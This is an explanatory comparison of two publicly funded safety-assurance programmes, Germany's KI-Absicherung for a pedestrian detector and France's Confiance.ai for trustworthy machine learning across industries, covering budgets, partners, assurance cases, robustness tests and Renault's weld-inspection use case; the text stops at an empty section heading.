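# Confiance.ai and Germany's KI-Absicherung compared

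## What were the two programmes, and who paid for them?

Confiance.ai (France, 2021–2024) and KI-Absicherung (Germany, 2019–2022) were industrial research programmes on how to show that a system containing artificial intelligence is safe enough for uses in which its errors can injure people. Each received a large state contribution, and their budgets were nearly the same size. KI-Absicherung (roughly "safeguarding AI") tried to build a complete safety argument for a single function, the detection of pedestrians by an automated car. Confiance.ai ("confiance" is French for trust) aimed to produce an engineering method and software tools that makers of aircraft, warships, industrial gases and cars could all use.

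### The problem they shared

A deep neural network (DNN) is a many-layered model that learns its behaviour from data instead of following written rules. To make a pedestrian detector, engineers collect images in which people have marked every pedestrian, and a training procedure adjusts the network's numerical weights, often millions of them, until its output matches the marks. Julien Chiaroni, who directed the French state initiative to which Confiance.ai belonged, describes the data in *Building trust* as a means to "approximate" a model that a conventional developer would program. Nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like. An engineer can require the detector to find every person within fifty metres, but cannot turn that requirement into a statement about pixels, so there is no full specification to check the network against.

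This undercuts the way safety engineers normally work. They break a requirement into smaller ones until each corresponds to a piece of code, review the code, and test it until every branch has run. With a DNN, one photograph sends numbers through practically every line of the program, so a test with a single image would achieve almost perfect coverage and establish nothing. The behaviour that matters depends on the weights, which no reviewer can read. *KI Absicherung*, from fortiss, a research institute that worked on the German project, says that established safeguarding processes do not transfer easily to machine learning. Fraunhofer IKS's *AI assurance* adds that minor changes to the input can lead to a completely different result. Engineers call this kind of weakness an insufficiency, meaning that it can cause a failure although nothing is broken.

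Showing by testing that a detector has a very low miss rate takes a very large number of tests. Suppose a manufacturer wants to claim, with 95 percent confidence, that its detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in a million. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no miss in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 percent at roughly n = 3/p. The detector would therefore have to spot about three million pedestrians in a row, and the claim would hold only for streets like the ones in the test. Chiaroni asks how anyone can carry out "enough" tests, and what "enough" would mean, but leaves the question open.

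Two road-vehicle standards cover different kinds of hazard. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as a loose camera cable or a memory fault that corrupts the image. ISO 21448, usually known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers systems that work as built but perform inadequately, or that people foreseeably misuse. Most concerns about DNNs fall under ISO 21448. For example, a detector might miss a woman behind an open umbrella even though the hardware is working correctly. How much the miss matters depends on the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, light and traffic in which the system is meant to work. It may be acceptable in a detector meant for dry motorways in daylight, but not in one meant for city junctions in November.

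An assurance case is the usual way to combine all this into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. KI-Absicherung's documents call it a "safety argumentation". The main claim might be that the detector leaves an acceptably low risk of hitting someone within its operational design domain. Narrower claims support it, for example that the training data cover the pedestrians the car will meet, that rain on the lens does not disrupt the network, and that a monitor detects when the network's output is uncertain. Each of these needs evidence in the form of a test result, an analysis or a development record. Even if all the narrower claims are true, it is hard to show that together they establish the main one.

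### KI-Absicherung: an industry project

The German car makers' association, the VDA, initiated KI-Absicherung as part of its flagship initiative on autonomous and connected driving. The Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs partly funded the project under the government's AI strategy. It ran from 1 July 2019 to 30 June 2022. Volkswagen led the consortium, and Fraunhofer IAIS, a public research institute for data analysis, was deputy leader and scientific coordinator.

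According to Nagel (2022) in *KI-Absicherung*, a final report from the German subsidiary of the car-parts supplier Valeo, the partners wanted to show for the first time a workable way to safeguard AI modules, a "code of practice" that experts would accept. They aimed to turn the black box into an ever lighter "greybox", whose behaviour engineers can observe, assess and influence. They also planned to talk to standards bodies and certifiers to support an industry consensus on how to test AI.

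Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving*, the press release for the project's closing event, goes further and says the project created such a consensus. Fraunhofer IAIS was the project's deputy leader, so it was judging its own work, and it is hard to see how the consensus could extend much beyond the partners. They did not include Mercedes-Benz, or any of the vehicle authorities and testing organisations that would have to accept the argument before a car goes on sale.

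KI-Absicherung also had a narrow technical scope. Nagel explains that it dealt with individual AI functions, while a separate project, VVM, worked on validating the whole chain of functions in the vehicle. Even a flawless safety argument from KI-Absicherung would therefore have covered only the detector.

The project had five subprojects. One wrote the detection algorithms, a second generated synthetic images for training and testing, and a third built methods for finding and reducing weaknesses. The fourth put together the assurance strategy, and the fifth handled management and talks with standards bodies. Nagel counts 147 defined results, including 81 documents, 31 pieces of software and 11 neural networks. The timetable was tight, and nearly everything had to run in parallel. First versions of the methods were due in month 18, but the first derivation of safety requirements for the AI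 function was not due until month 24. The partners therefore had to start building many of their tools before they knew exactly what the assurance argument would require.

KI-Absicherung was the first of four projects in the "KI Familie" (AI family), which the same ministry funded. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) page *KI-Familie* lists the other three as KI Delta Learning, KI Data Tooling and KI Wissen. Roughly, these dealt with extending and adapting existing AI modules, handling training and test data, and combining machine learning with prior knowledge, respectively.

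The family has since gained a project called Safe AI Engineering. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering* gives its dates as March 2025 to February 2028 and its budget as €34.5 million. DLR's *Project Safe AI Engineering* describes its test case, which is again pedestrian recognition, but now over the AI function's whole life cycle. Mercedes-Benz, the Federal Highway Research Institute and the testing company TÜV AI.Lab are now partners.

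### Confiance.ai: a state challenge

In France the initiative came from the government. A *Grand Défi* (grand challenge) is a public investment programme for disruptive technology, and PRISSMA's *AI Grand Challenges* lists five that concern AI. The one on securing and certifying AI-based systems has three pillars. Confiance.ai, the technology pillar, dealt with design and industrialisation. The second, around the PRISSMA project, deals with evaluation. The third deals with the standards needed for certification, for which AFNOR, the French standards body, drew up a roadmap. Chiaroni likewise argues that industry has to design safe systems, somebody has to assess them, and a regulatory environment has to exist in which they can eventually be certified. Germany's KI-Absicherung had no such division of labour and handled its contacts with standards bodies through its management subproject.

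IRT SystemX, a technological research institute, led Confiance.ai from its start in January 2021, with sites at Paris-Saclay and Toulouse. The programme's president was Fabien Mangeant of the gas company Air Liquide, according to the title slide of his *Stratégies d'industrialisation de l'IA de confiance pour les applications industrielles critiques* (2025). The programme's press release of October 2021, *"Confiance.ai" programme* (2021), gives the aim as industrialising AI in critical products and services through a "sovereign, open, interoperable and sustainable" platform of tools covering everything from design to maintenance. Political independence was therefore also an aim, though it had little to do with safety engineering. KI-Absicherung also had an aim beyond safety, since its partners wanted to keep German car makers competitive.

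The partners began with six use cases:

- understanding a scene from camera images
- inspecting welds
- forecasting demand for liquid air
- interpreting aerial photographs
- visual control in industry
- avoiding collisions between unmanned aircraft and other traffic

Confiance.ai used the word "critical" for uses where an error costs money as well as those where an error can kill. In *Methods and tools for trusted AI* (2021), Juliette Mattioli of Thales and Rodolphe Gelin of Renault presented the programme's seven linked projects and its roadmap. The roadmap began in 2021 with learned models in uses of low criticality. By 2024 it was to reach highly critical uses and hybrid AI, which combines learned models with explicit knowledge.

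Confiance.ai seems not to have got as far as hybrid AI. ActuIA's *Confiance.ai a European roadmap for the industrialization of trustworthy AI* dates the programme's end to September 2024 and lists hybrid approaches among the challenges for the next phase. In June 2026 SystemX announced a follow-up project on trust in generative and hybrid AI (IRT SystemX, *Industrial and responsible AI*, 2026).

### Budgets

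Fraunhofer IAIS puts KI-Absicherung's total funding at €41 million, of which the ministry contributed €19.2 million. For Confiance.ai, VDE's *Franco-German alliance develops label for trustworthy artificial intelligence (AI)* (2022) puts the French state's contribution at €30 million. VDE is a German technology association that signed a cooperation agreement with Confiance.ai, but a French government document supports its figure. The Ministry of the Economy's *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2021) gives Confiance.ai €45 million, of which €15 million is private investment, leaving €30 million from the state.

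| | KI-Absicherung | Confiance.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | July 2019 – June 2022 (3 years) | January 2021 – September 2024 (planned as 4 years) |
| Total budget | €41 million | €45 million |
| Public money | €19.2 million | €30 million |
| Public share | 47% | 67% |
| Total per year | €13.7 million | €11.3 million as planned; about €12 million over the actual duration |
| Public money per year | €6.4 million | €7.5 million as planned; about €8 million over the actual duration |
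| Main partners | 24 | 13 |
| Sectors | Cars | Aeronautics, cars, defence, energy, manufacturing and others |
| Use cases | Pedestrian detection | Six at the start, more later |

Germany thus spent somewhat more per year on one function in one industry than France spent on half a dozen use cases across several industries. The French state paid two thirds of its programme's cost, while the German state paid a little under half. The German partners put in about €22 million of their own money, compared with €15 million from French private investors. The larger German industry contribution fits the projects' origins, since the car industry had asked for the German one.

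I would not lean on these shares too heavily, though.

The French figures date from 2021 and are planned amounts, not final accounts. Some German partners, such as the German Aerospace Center, are themselves largely publicly funded, so the true public share of the German programme was probably above 47 percent. The French sources differ on where the €30 million came from, though not on the amount. PRISSMA names the Innovation and Industry Fund as the funder of the grand challenges, while VDE and ActuIA name France 2030, a later national investment plan.

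According to the 2021 press release, Confiance.ai also involved more than 300 full-time equivalents. This is probably a total of about 300 person-years. Employing 300 people for four years on €45 million would allow only €37,500 per person per year, even with nothing spent on equipment.

### Partners, and how to count them

Fraunhofer IAIS lists 24 German partners: four car makers (Volkswagen, Audi, BMW and Opel), five suppliers, seven technology firms and eight research institutes. Fraunhofer IKS counts 28. *KI Absicherung*, a page by Bär, one of the project's researchers, shows that the other four were outside participants. Three were technology companies (BIT Technology Solutions, neurocat and understand.ai), and the fourth, EICT, handled project management.

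It is less certain that all 24 were founding partners. *Safeguarding of AI based perception for autonomous driving*, a Technical University of Munich page, lists the suppliers Hella and Visteon and the self-driving company AID, none of which appears in the closing release. Some firms probably left, and others changed their names.

The 13 core partners of Confiance.ai were nine companies (Air Liquide, Airbus, Atos, Naval Group, Renault, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales and Valeo) and four research organisations (CEA, Inria, IRT Saint Exupéry and SystemX). These 13 are the right number to compare with Germany's 24, since higher French counts include partners that joined later. A call for scientific proposals brought in 11 laboratories in 2021, a few specialist organisations followed, and a second call sought about a dozen start-ups and small firms, which took the expected total past 40. Morvan's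 *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems* (2024), the programme's closing white paper, counts over 50 partners, while IRT SystemX's *Trustworthy AI* says nearly 50. A single VDE page gives conflicting figures of about 40 partners in all and 50 start-ups and small firms on top of the core group.

One corporate group, Valeo, belonged to both programmes. The French parent company was a core partner of Confiance.ai, and its subsidiary Valeo Schalter und Sensoren, of Bietigheim-Bissingen near Stuttgart, was a partner in KI-Absicherung. The subsidiary took part in all five KI-Absicherung subprojects and led the work packages on combining camera and lidar (laser-scanner) data, on checking the inner workings of networks for plausibility, and on describing the range of situations a detector may face. The programmes overlapped for eighteen months, from January 2021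 to June 2022, so Valeo had staff in both at once. Know-how could have passed between the French and German programmes this way, but shared membership does not prove that any method did.

Opel is a second, weaker link between the two programmes. The French PSA group bought Opel from General Motors in 2017, so the company was French-owned when KI-Absicherung began. In January 2021, halfway through the project, PSA merged with Fiat Chrysler to form Stellantis, which is legally based in the Netherlands. Neither PSA nor Stellantis was a core partner of Confiance.ai, whose only car maker was Renault.

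According to the French Ministry of the Economy, Inria and DFKI, the German research centre for AI, had an agreement to carry out a Franco-German research roadmap that ministers had adopted in October 2019. Inria was a core partner in the French programme, and DFKI was a partner in KI-Absicherung.

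## How did KI-Absicherung argue that a pedestrian detector is safe?

KI-Absicherung's partners assumed that a pedestrian detector would sometimes fail. According to the German Aerospace Center's final report on the project (2022), they considered a neural network too complex and too dependent on its data for anyone to argue easily that it is safe by itself. Their argument therefore had to cover the images used to train the network, the tests that exposed its weaknesses, and the other parts of the car that might detect a pedestrian it missed.

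### The detector and its data

The first subproject built the detectors that everyone else would examine, using common kinds of deep neural networks to detect pedestrians at city junctions. Some drew a flat box around each person in a camera image. Others estimated a box in three dimensions, with or without lidar, or the posture of the body. Engineers score a box by its intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Judging depth from a single camera turned out to be hard. Nagel reports that even when Valeo gave an early network perfect flat boxes to start from, its three-dimensional boxes reached an average IoU of only about 16 percent.

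Labelled pedestrians were also scarce. KITTI, a widely used public dataset for three-dimensional detection, had 4,487 of them against 28,742 cars. The second subproject therefore rendered artificial street scenes. A rendering program stores the position of every figure, so it can label the images correctly, and developers can create scenes that a camera car would rarely record. To decide which scenes to create, the partners wrote an ontology, a machine-readable catalogue of what may appear at a junction and how those things relate, down to whether a pedestrian wears sunglasses. DLR searched recordings of real traffic movements for corner cases, situations in which a detector unexpectedly fails.

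Faulty boxes in the third release of the rendered data held back Valeo's algorithm, and another box fault caused delays with the fourth. Valeo gave up a plan to adapt a lidar detector to sensors mounted at other heights because the dataset came late and the sensor data had timing problems. In December 2020 the project's images still varied too little in weather and light for some experiments, so Valeo used Synthia, a public set of rendered street scenes.

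Tests on rendered pedestrians are evidence about real ones only if the network performs similarly on both. DLR describes the project's dataset as a prototype for judging whether synthetic data can replace real data. Valeo planned to measure how performance changes between rendered datasets of different quality, and how many photorealistic images it would take to close the gap. The experiments Nagel reports from this work package addressed other questions. One compared networks trained for a single season, time of day or kind of weather with networks trained on all seven conditions, and the specialised networks generally did better in their own condition. This result doesn't show how well a detector trained on rendered pedestrians finds real ones.

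### Four classes of method

The third subproject collected methods for finding and reducing insufficiencies. Nagel sorts them by how deeply they intervene and compares them with medical examinations, which range from watching a patient to operating:

- With external methods, developers treat the network as a closed box. They add noise or fog to an image, for example, and watch whether the output changes.
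- With introspective methods, they look inside. A heat map marks the pixels that contributed most to a decision. If those pixels lie outside the pedestrian's box, the network may be relying on the background.
- Other methods change the network itself, for instance by training it on distorted images so that it tolerates distortion.
- Aggregated methods combine the other three.

One of Valeo's experiments shows why it is risky to generalise from a single trained network. The company trained the same network four times, with the same procedure and the same real driving images, to label each pixel as road, person, fence and so on. The four copies scored almost the same, with mean IoUs between 56.6 and 57.7 percent, but they made different mistakes. Valeo measured how much the mistakes differed with what it called an oracle test, which combines the copies by taking the answer of whichever one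 is right. Two copies together reached 64.2 percent and all four reached 68.1 percent. A car could not combine them this way, since doing so requires knowing the correct answer. Averaging the outputs of three copies, which a car could do, raised the score only to 59.1 percent.

A manufacturer that retrains its detector, even on identical data, may therefore get the same overall score but different blind spots. The manufacturer would then have to gather its evidence about particular failures again.

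### The safety contract

The partners in the fourth subproject built the assurance case. They began with the harm to avoid, a car injuring a pedestrian, and looked for actions of the car that could cause it. The central one was failing to brake when a pedestrian is inside the zone that is critical at the current speed. They then traced this failure back to possible causes in the car's perception and derived a requirement on the network from each cause.

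They planned to state these requirements as safety contracts. A contract pairs guarantees, which the detector must meet, with assumptions about its surroundings. "Detect a pedestrian on the road" is too vague to be a guarantee, so engineers have to specify who counts as a pedestrian, from what distance the detector must find them, and how much of the body a parked car may hide. The assumptions include a camera signal of known quality and another component that checks the detector's output over time and compares it with radar and lidar.

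Contracts also let teams divide the work. One team can show that a guarantee holds, and a team working higher up in the argument can use the guarantee without knowing the details. But Nagel concedes that experts partly use their discretion to decide when the evidence for a guarantee is sufficient. At the end of 2020, the partners were still debating what a guarantee could mean for a component whose outputs are inherently uncertain.

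### A worked example

The draft of ISO 21448 that the project worked with called for numerical acceptance criteria but did not supply them. As an illustration, project researchers proposed a remaining accuracy rate (RAR) of 95 percent, with the remaining errors spread equally across all scenarios. The RAR is the share of inputs on which the network is both correct and confident, meaning that its confidence score exceeds a threshold such as 70 percent:

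RAR = correct detections above the confidence threshold / all inputs

Take 10,000 invented images, each showing one pedestrian, of which 9,000 are daytime scenes and 1,000 are night scenes.

| Images | Number | Correct and confident | RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 9,000 | 8,730 | 97.0% |
| Night | 1,000 | 830 | 83.0% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,560 | 95.6% |

The network scores above 95 percent overall but fails the criterion. It falls short on 17 percent of the night images and only 3 percent of the day images, but the night failures have little effect on the average because most of the images are day images.

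The RAR also doesn't distinguish between failures of very different severity. Suppose that the network's confidence score is low on 400 of the remaining 440 images, and that it is wrong with high confidence on the other 40. The car can react to low confidence, perhaps by slowing down or relying more on lidar, but it gets no such warning about the 40 confident errors.

A target of 95 percent makes sense for a device that protects lives only because the contract assumes that another component will catch most of the pedestrians this one misses. If that component overlooked one in a thousand of the pedestrians in the 440 images, the combined miss rate would be 0.044 × 0.001, or about one in 23,000. The one-in-a-thousand figure is the weak point, because fog that hides a pedestrian from the camera can weaken the lidar too. Engineers therefore have to measure the second component on exactly the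 pedestrians that the first one misses, since its average performance would overstate how well it detects them.

Flawless test results would not have proved the detector safe either. By the 3/n rule behind the earlier figure of three million pedestrians, 10,000 independent images with no misses would put the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate at 0.03 percent, or one miss in roughly 3,300. For the 1,000 night images alone, the bound would be 0.3 percent. Dividing the images further by rain, distance or clothing leaves fewer in each group and raises the bound again. The rule also applies only to independent images, and successive video frames of one person are far from independent.

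### Four categories of evidence

Measured failure rates are therefore only one of the project's four categories of evidence. Another is tests for particular insufficiencies, such as whether the network still finds pedestrians when developers add artificial rain. These tests also indicate how far the measured rates generalize. If a little blur changes the output, good results on the test images are weak evidence of good results on slightly different ones.

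The other two categories concern countermeasures and whether they work. Some countermeasures are used during development. For example, researchers used an analysis tool to plot each pedestrian's size in the image against how well the network had marked that pedestrian. The network generally did better on larger figures, but it did badly on some large ones, and a closer look showed that some of these were riding bicycles. This gave the developers a specific suspicion to check, which an average score would not have revealed. Other countermeasures run while the car is driving, such as a monitor that raises an alarm when the camera images no longer resemble the training data.

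### From evidence to argument

Machine-learning specialists understand how a method affects a network but seldom know what a safety case needs from it. The project therefore brought them together with safety engineers, first in workshops on single methods and then in longer "evidence workstreams", each on a shared problem. In a workstream, a method developer implemented a countermeasure, a data engineer checked that there were enough suitable images, and a test engineer designed a test of the countermeasure. A safety engineer, whom the partners called a "safety buddy", judged whether the result could support a claim. If the countermeasure failed its test, the group combined it with others or picked a new one from a catalogue.

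The partners drew the resulting argument in goal structuring notation (GSN), a tree-shaped diagram that links each claim, through a strategy for arguing it, to narrower claims and finally to evidence. Notes on the branches record assumptions and context. A simplified branch on blurred images might run like this:

- Claim: the detector tolerates motion blur within its operational design domain.
  - Strategy: compare its performance on clean images and on artificially blurred copies.
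    - Claim: the artificial blur resembles real blur. Evidence: a comparison with camera recordings.
    - Claim: the images represent the operational design domain. Evidence: an analysis of coverage.
    - Claim: performance on the blurred copies stays above the required level. Evidence: a test report.

The layout makes it easy to see where a critic could challenge the argument. For example, a good test report is weak evidence if nobody has supported the claim that the blur is realistic.

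Valeo supplied the safety buddy for the workstream on "brittleness", the tendency of a network to fail when an image changes slightly. Its argument covered strong sunlight, random noise and motion blur, and compared an ordinary network with one trained to withstand distortion. Valeo tried using Dempster–Shafer theory to express how firmly the results supported the claims. The theory allows an expert to leave part of a judgement uncommitted. For example, an expert might assign 0.7 to "the claim holds", 0.1 to "it fails" and 0.2 to "cannot tell". Support for the claim then lies between 0.7 and 0.9, and the width of the interval shows how much the expert left undecided. The theory has rules for combining such judgements up the tree, but an expert still has to turn test results into the numbers at the bottom.

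The tree changed considerably during the project. The partners first planned to argue separately that the detector's specification, data and implementation were sufficient, but in 2021 they judged this approach less promising and reorganised the work around the workstreams. They also left out an argument based on a heat-map method because no experiment yet supported it. That decision was disciplined, but it also shows how unfinished some branches were.

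### Testing the monitors

An early version of the argument relied on a monitor from Bosch, and Valeo checked whether it worked. The monitor was a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on one kind of image should reconstruct other kinds badly, so a large reconstruction error could be a sign that the car has left familiar conditions.

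Valeo trained the autoencoder on rendered dawn scenes and tested it on scenes with rain, autumn weather and winter nights. The reconstruction errors for familiar and unfamiliar scenes overlapped too much to distinguish the two. Five other measures did no better. Valeo also inspected about 50 further images by eye and found no link between the reconstruction error and the accuracy of a network that labelled the same scenes. Nagel concludes that the monitor's effectiveness for its intended use could not be confirmed.

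In the same half-year, Valeo had more success with its own design, which reconstructs the image from the internal features of the labelling network. The company trained it on 2,392 dawn images, then tested it on 1,775 other dawn images and on 13,921 images from ten other conditions, including fog, night and summer. Reconstruction quality was mostly between 18 and 22 decibels for dawn and between 13 and 20 for the rest. Because these ranges overlap, single images were often ambiguous, but averages over 50 images separated the two groups completely.

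At the dataset's rate of five images a second, 50 images take ten seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h covers about 140 metres. The monitor might detect nightfall, but it would be too slow for a sudden bank of fog. Averaging over ten images cuts the delay to two seconds, or 28 metres, but brings back some of the overlap. Nagel expects a higher frame rate to shorten the wait. Doubling the frame rate may not halve the wait, though, because images taken closer together are more alike.

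### Did the project make safety provable?

DLR says the project aimed to make the safety of AI-based driving functions *nachweisbar*, meaning provable or, more loosely, demonstrable. According to the same report, the partners worked on the safety argument without claiming they could produce a complete safety proof for any particular pedestrian detector. They wanted an agreed method, worked out on an example, with a test strategy and test plan that could serve as a starting point for approving products.

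This is a fair reply to the complaint that the project produced no approved detector, but a less convincing defence of the method. The obvious way to test a method for building safety arguments is to build a complete argument and let a sceptical outsider attack it, and the project did not go that far.

The example was also narrow, because in June 2021 the project's test results mainly concerned finding pedestrians in 2D images. Nagel writes that the partners had largely ignored the other parts of perception and planning, and that Valeo assumed fictitious algorithms for those parts when it studied how far the results could be extrapolated. A car brakes based on a sequence of images. Missing a pedestrian in one frame out of twenty may be harmless, but missing one in twenty consecutive frames can be fatal. A miss rate per image does not show whether the misses are scattered or consecutive.

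The statistical evidence was also weaker than the argument needed. The partners considered repeating their benchmark tests with different splits of the data into training and test sets, but decided against it because of the computing time. Nagel warns that when developers report a single run, the apparent benefit of a safety mechanism can be a lucky outlier. Valeo looked for a substitute for retraining networks from scratch that needed less computation, but its substitute produced less variation than retraining did, so it could serve only as a first approximation.

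Project researchers thought a convincing assurance case was possible under three conditions. The system's designers must openly allow for the network's insufficiencies, they must be able to determine the remaining failure rate with sufficient confidence, and somebody must define how much remaining risk society and the law will accept. KI-Absicherung did the most on the first condition. Limited data and computing time hindered its work on the second, and a group of manufacturers and research institutes could not settle the third on its own.

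The successor project, Safe AI Engineering, is better placed to address some of these points. It covers the detector's life cycle, so it should consider what happens when a manufacturer retrains the detector or conditions on the road change. Its partners include a road research institute and a testing company, so people from outside the car industry can challenge the safety argument while it is still being developed.

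## How did Confiance.ai try to make AI trustworthy across industries?

KI-Absicherung's partners had to argue for the safety of only one function, so they could discuss specifics such as braking distances and parked cars. Confiance.ai's partners needed instructions that would work for engineers at both a gas company and an aircraft maker. They focused on the order of the work and set out what engineers should specify, measure and record at each stage, whatever the component is for. They also limited the subject to machine learning. *MBSE to Support Engineering of Trustworthy AI-Based Critical Systems*, a 2024 paper by Awadid, Robert and Langlois on how the programme assembled its method, explains that they did so because companies mostly consider this technique for their products.

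### Seven projects

The programme divided the work among seven projects, EC1 to EC7. In 2021 Mattioli and Gelin gave examples of what each would produce:

| Project | Subject | Planned outputs |
|---|---|---|
| EC1 | Integration | Trials of tools on industrial use cases; an engineering workbench |
| EC2 | Process and methodology | A taxonomy of trustworthy AI; an engineering handbook |
| EC3 | Characterisation | Robustness tests for black-box components; quality checks for knowledge-based AI |
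| EC4 | Design | Iterative ways to build trustworthy learned models; certified architectures for specific applications |
| EC5 | Data and knowledge | Ways to build and characterise trustworthy databases |
| EC6 | Certification | Analysis of AI risks; support for qualification based on assurance cases |
| EC7 | Embedded components | Safe compression of neural networks; robust code generation |

EC7 dealt with fitting networks onto the processors in cars and aircraft. A network trained on large computers often has to be shrunk to fit, which can change its behaviour.

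The roadmap ran from low-criticality uses in 2021, through medium-criticality ones, to highly critical ones in 2024. In *The wall of safety for AI*, Braunschweig, Gelin and Terrier (2022) give a use in which a human remains in the loop as an example of low criticality. It is hard to tell how far the partners got. The two use cases with the most published detail, weld inspection and bottle counting, are near the low end because people can still check the results. The European Trustworthy AI Association's *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025) also lists autonomous landing, which would be near the top, but gives no results for it.

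### The method, step by step

*Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (Mattioli, Delaborde et al., 2022) set out the sequence after the programme's first year. One example is Renault's weld inspection, in which a neural network judges from a photograph whether a weld on a car body is sound.

Engineers first write the specification, which turns what the whole system must achieve into requirements on the learned component and defines that component's operational design domain. The published domain for the weld camera covers a stated range of brightness, variable blur from the vibrating production line, seams rotated by up to 10 degrees either way and parts shifted by up to 5 millimetres. Engineers then assign each requirement to the model, the data or both, so that none is overlooked. They send any requirements they add along the way to the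 people assessing the safety of the whole system.

In the data stage, engineers describe each image by the conditions that matter, such as brightness, angle and type of seam, and check that the collection covers the domain, including rare cases. This quickly becomes difficult. The weld dataset has 22,851 images of three different seams, but only 500 show defects, according to *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, the page for a public contest held in 2025. Dividing brightness and angle into four bands each would give 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 combinations, with an average of about ten defective welds per combination. Engineers also have to split the images into training, tuning and final test sets.

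Next they choose a type of model, train it and adjust its settings. They also decide whether anyone will need an explanation of the model's decisions, which may narrow the choice of model.

Evaluation covers properties such as robustness as well as accuracy. To measure robustness, engineers first run the model on disturbed images and record how much its answers change. If the results are satisfactory, they move on to formal verification, which means proving mathematically that the model has a stated property, such as giving the same answer under any disturbance below a certain size. Awadid and colleagues recommend this order because proofs are resource-intensive, and there is little point in attempting one for a model that has already failed the tests.

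The programme draws the cycle as a W. Systems engineers usually draw development as a V, with specifications down the left arm and the matching tests up the right. Confiance.ai added a second V, so that the first covers training the model on a development computer and the second covers deploying it on the hardware that will run it. Thales' *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems*, published in January 2026, reproduces the diagram and explains that in the second V, engineers rerun the test data on the target hardware and measure the longest running time, memory use and power consumption to check whether the transfer has made the model worse.

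Monitoring continues while the system is in use. Braunschweig and colleagues wanted components that raise an alert as they approach the edge of their operational design domain and stop once they leave it. The weld classifier has to output "unknown" for an image outside its domain, and the image goes to an operator. This works well in a factory, where a weld can wait for an inspector, but a moving car needs a safe fallback within about a second.

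The programme took the method's overall structure from draft standards and the details from its own researchers, whom the modelling team interviewed. The team put both into Capella, a systems-engineering program, so that users can zoom in from the whole cycle to a single robustness test. Awadid and colleagues acknowledge that the model did not yet cover every step. The partners had tried each technique separately on a use case, but had not yet tried several in succession on the same one. That is a serious gap in a method promoted as end-to-end, because a mistake in one step can spoil the next. For instance, if engineers describe the operational design domain badly, they will test robustness against the wrong disturbances.

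### Scores and assurance cases

Engineers are supposed to choose trustworthiness attributes at the specification stage, design for them, measure them during evaluation and monitor them in use. The programme's researchers classified the attributes in more than one way. Mattioli, Pedroza and colleagues (2022), in work on combining learned and knowledge-based AI for safety-critical uses, sorted them by engineering discipline, with representativeness under data engineering and robustness under safety and cybersecurity. This makes clear which team is responsible for each attribute.

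In *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* (2023), Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues instead grouped them by technology, interaction, ethics and links to third parties such as certifiers. They admit that some notions, such as explainability, fit several groups and that they placed these arbitrarily.

The 2023 paper also proposes a way to turn the attributes into one score. Engineers pick the attributes that suit the use and the people affected, arrange them in a tree and attach a measure to each. They convert every measure to a scale from 0 (the property is absent) to 1 (the component fully satisfies the criterion), then combine the results.

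The last step is the difficult one. Take two invented detectors. Detector A scores 0.95 for accuracy and 0.40 for robustness, while detector B scores 0.70 for both. With weights of 0.6 for accuracy and 0.4 for robustness, the weighted sums are:

A = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.73

B = 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.70

A wins even though it performs poorly on disturbed images. Mattioli and colleagues suggest the Choquet integral as an alternative because it can treat two attributes as worth more together than separately. With two attributes, it equals the lower score plus the gap between the scores multiplied by the weight given to the better attribute alone. If accuracy alone has a weight of 0.3, A scores 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.55 ≈ 0.57 and B still scores 0.70, so B wins. Someone has to choose the 0.3, though, and this part of the approach was still in development in 2023.

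I think a total score is the wrong tool for deciding whether something is safe, because good results elsewhere can hide a failure on, say, night images. An assurance case makes that failure visible, since it leaves a claim in the argument unsupported. A total score may still help an engineer choose between two designs.

Confiance.ai used assurance cases as one method among many. According to IRT Saint Exupéry's *Confiance.AI Project*, the partners adopted them for verification and validation and built them into Capella, linking each claim to the design it concerns. Claims, such as "the classifier tolerates blur", come from the attributes, and evidence comes from the tools. The safety analysis determines how much evidence engineers need. Mattioli and colleagues note that the model may remain a black box if neither the safety assessment nor the component's specification requires robustness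 or explainability. IRT Saint Exupéry names no use case for which the partners completed an assurance case, whereas KI-Absicherung's main product was an assurance case for the pedestrian detector.

### Renault's weld inspection

Renault joined the programme with a weld classifier that already performed very well, but its factory quality managers did not trust it. The welds are on the chassis and affect the car's safety. The partners set out to build arguments that would persuade the managers.

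In the first year they added blur, dead pixels and brightness changes to the photographs and plotted how the errors grew with the size of each disturbance. Braunschweig and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knows the factory must still determine which disturbances occur there, how strong they get and how the curve relates to the quality requirement. CEA-List, a French public research institute, used its AIMOS software to compare how reliably different models handled low-quality images of rear-axle welds.

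The partners also produced heat maps so a quality manager could see whether the network relied on the weld or on something irrelevant beside it. After testing a dozen explanation methods and tools on various problems, the programme's researchers concluded that none was a full solution.

IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024) reports that the partners evaluated robustness, explainability and monitoring for the weld case, and calls this the first end-to-end evaluation of the method. The release does not give the share of defective welds that the classifier missed before or after the work, or report whether the managers changed their minds. The contest page suggests that their views had changed little, since in 2025 a human operator still inspected the welds every time, for legal reasons related to safety.

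The contest's organisers asked for a classifier that labels each weld "sound", "defective" or "unknown", and they penalised missed defects most heavily. Accuracy alone would have been misleading, because a program that labelled every weld "sound" would be right 97.8 percent of the time. The organisers also scored robustness, the use of uncertainty, the detection of images outside the domain and the quality of explanations.

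The Association reports that the overall trust score rose from 30 to 85 over more than a thousand submissions. This is progress on the organisers' own scale, but the Association does not say how it affected the number of missed defects. IRT SystemX's *Terms & Conditions* for the contest also allowed the organisers to adjust the formula during the four-week warm-up, so early and late scores may not be strictly comparable. The small number of defects also limits any safety claim. If the organisers held back 100 of the 500 defective welds and a classifier caught them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as 3 percent under the 3/n rule.

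### Bottles, aerial images and roads

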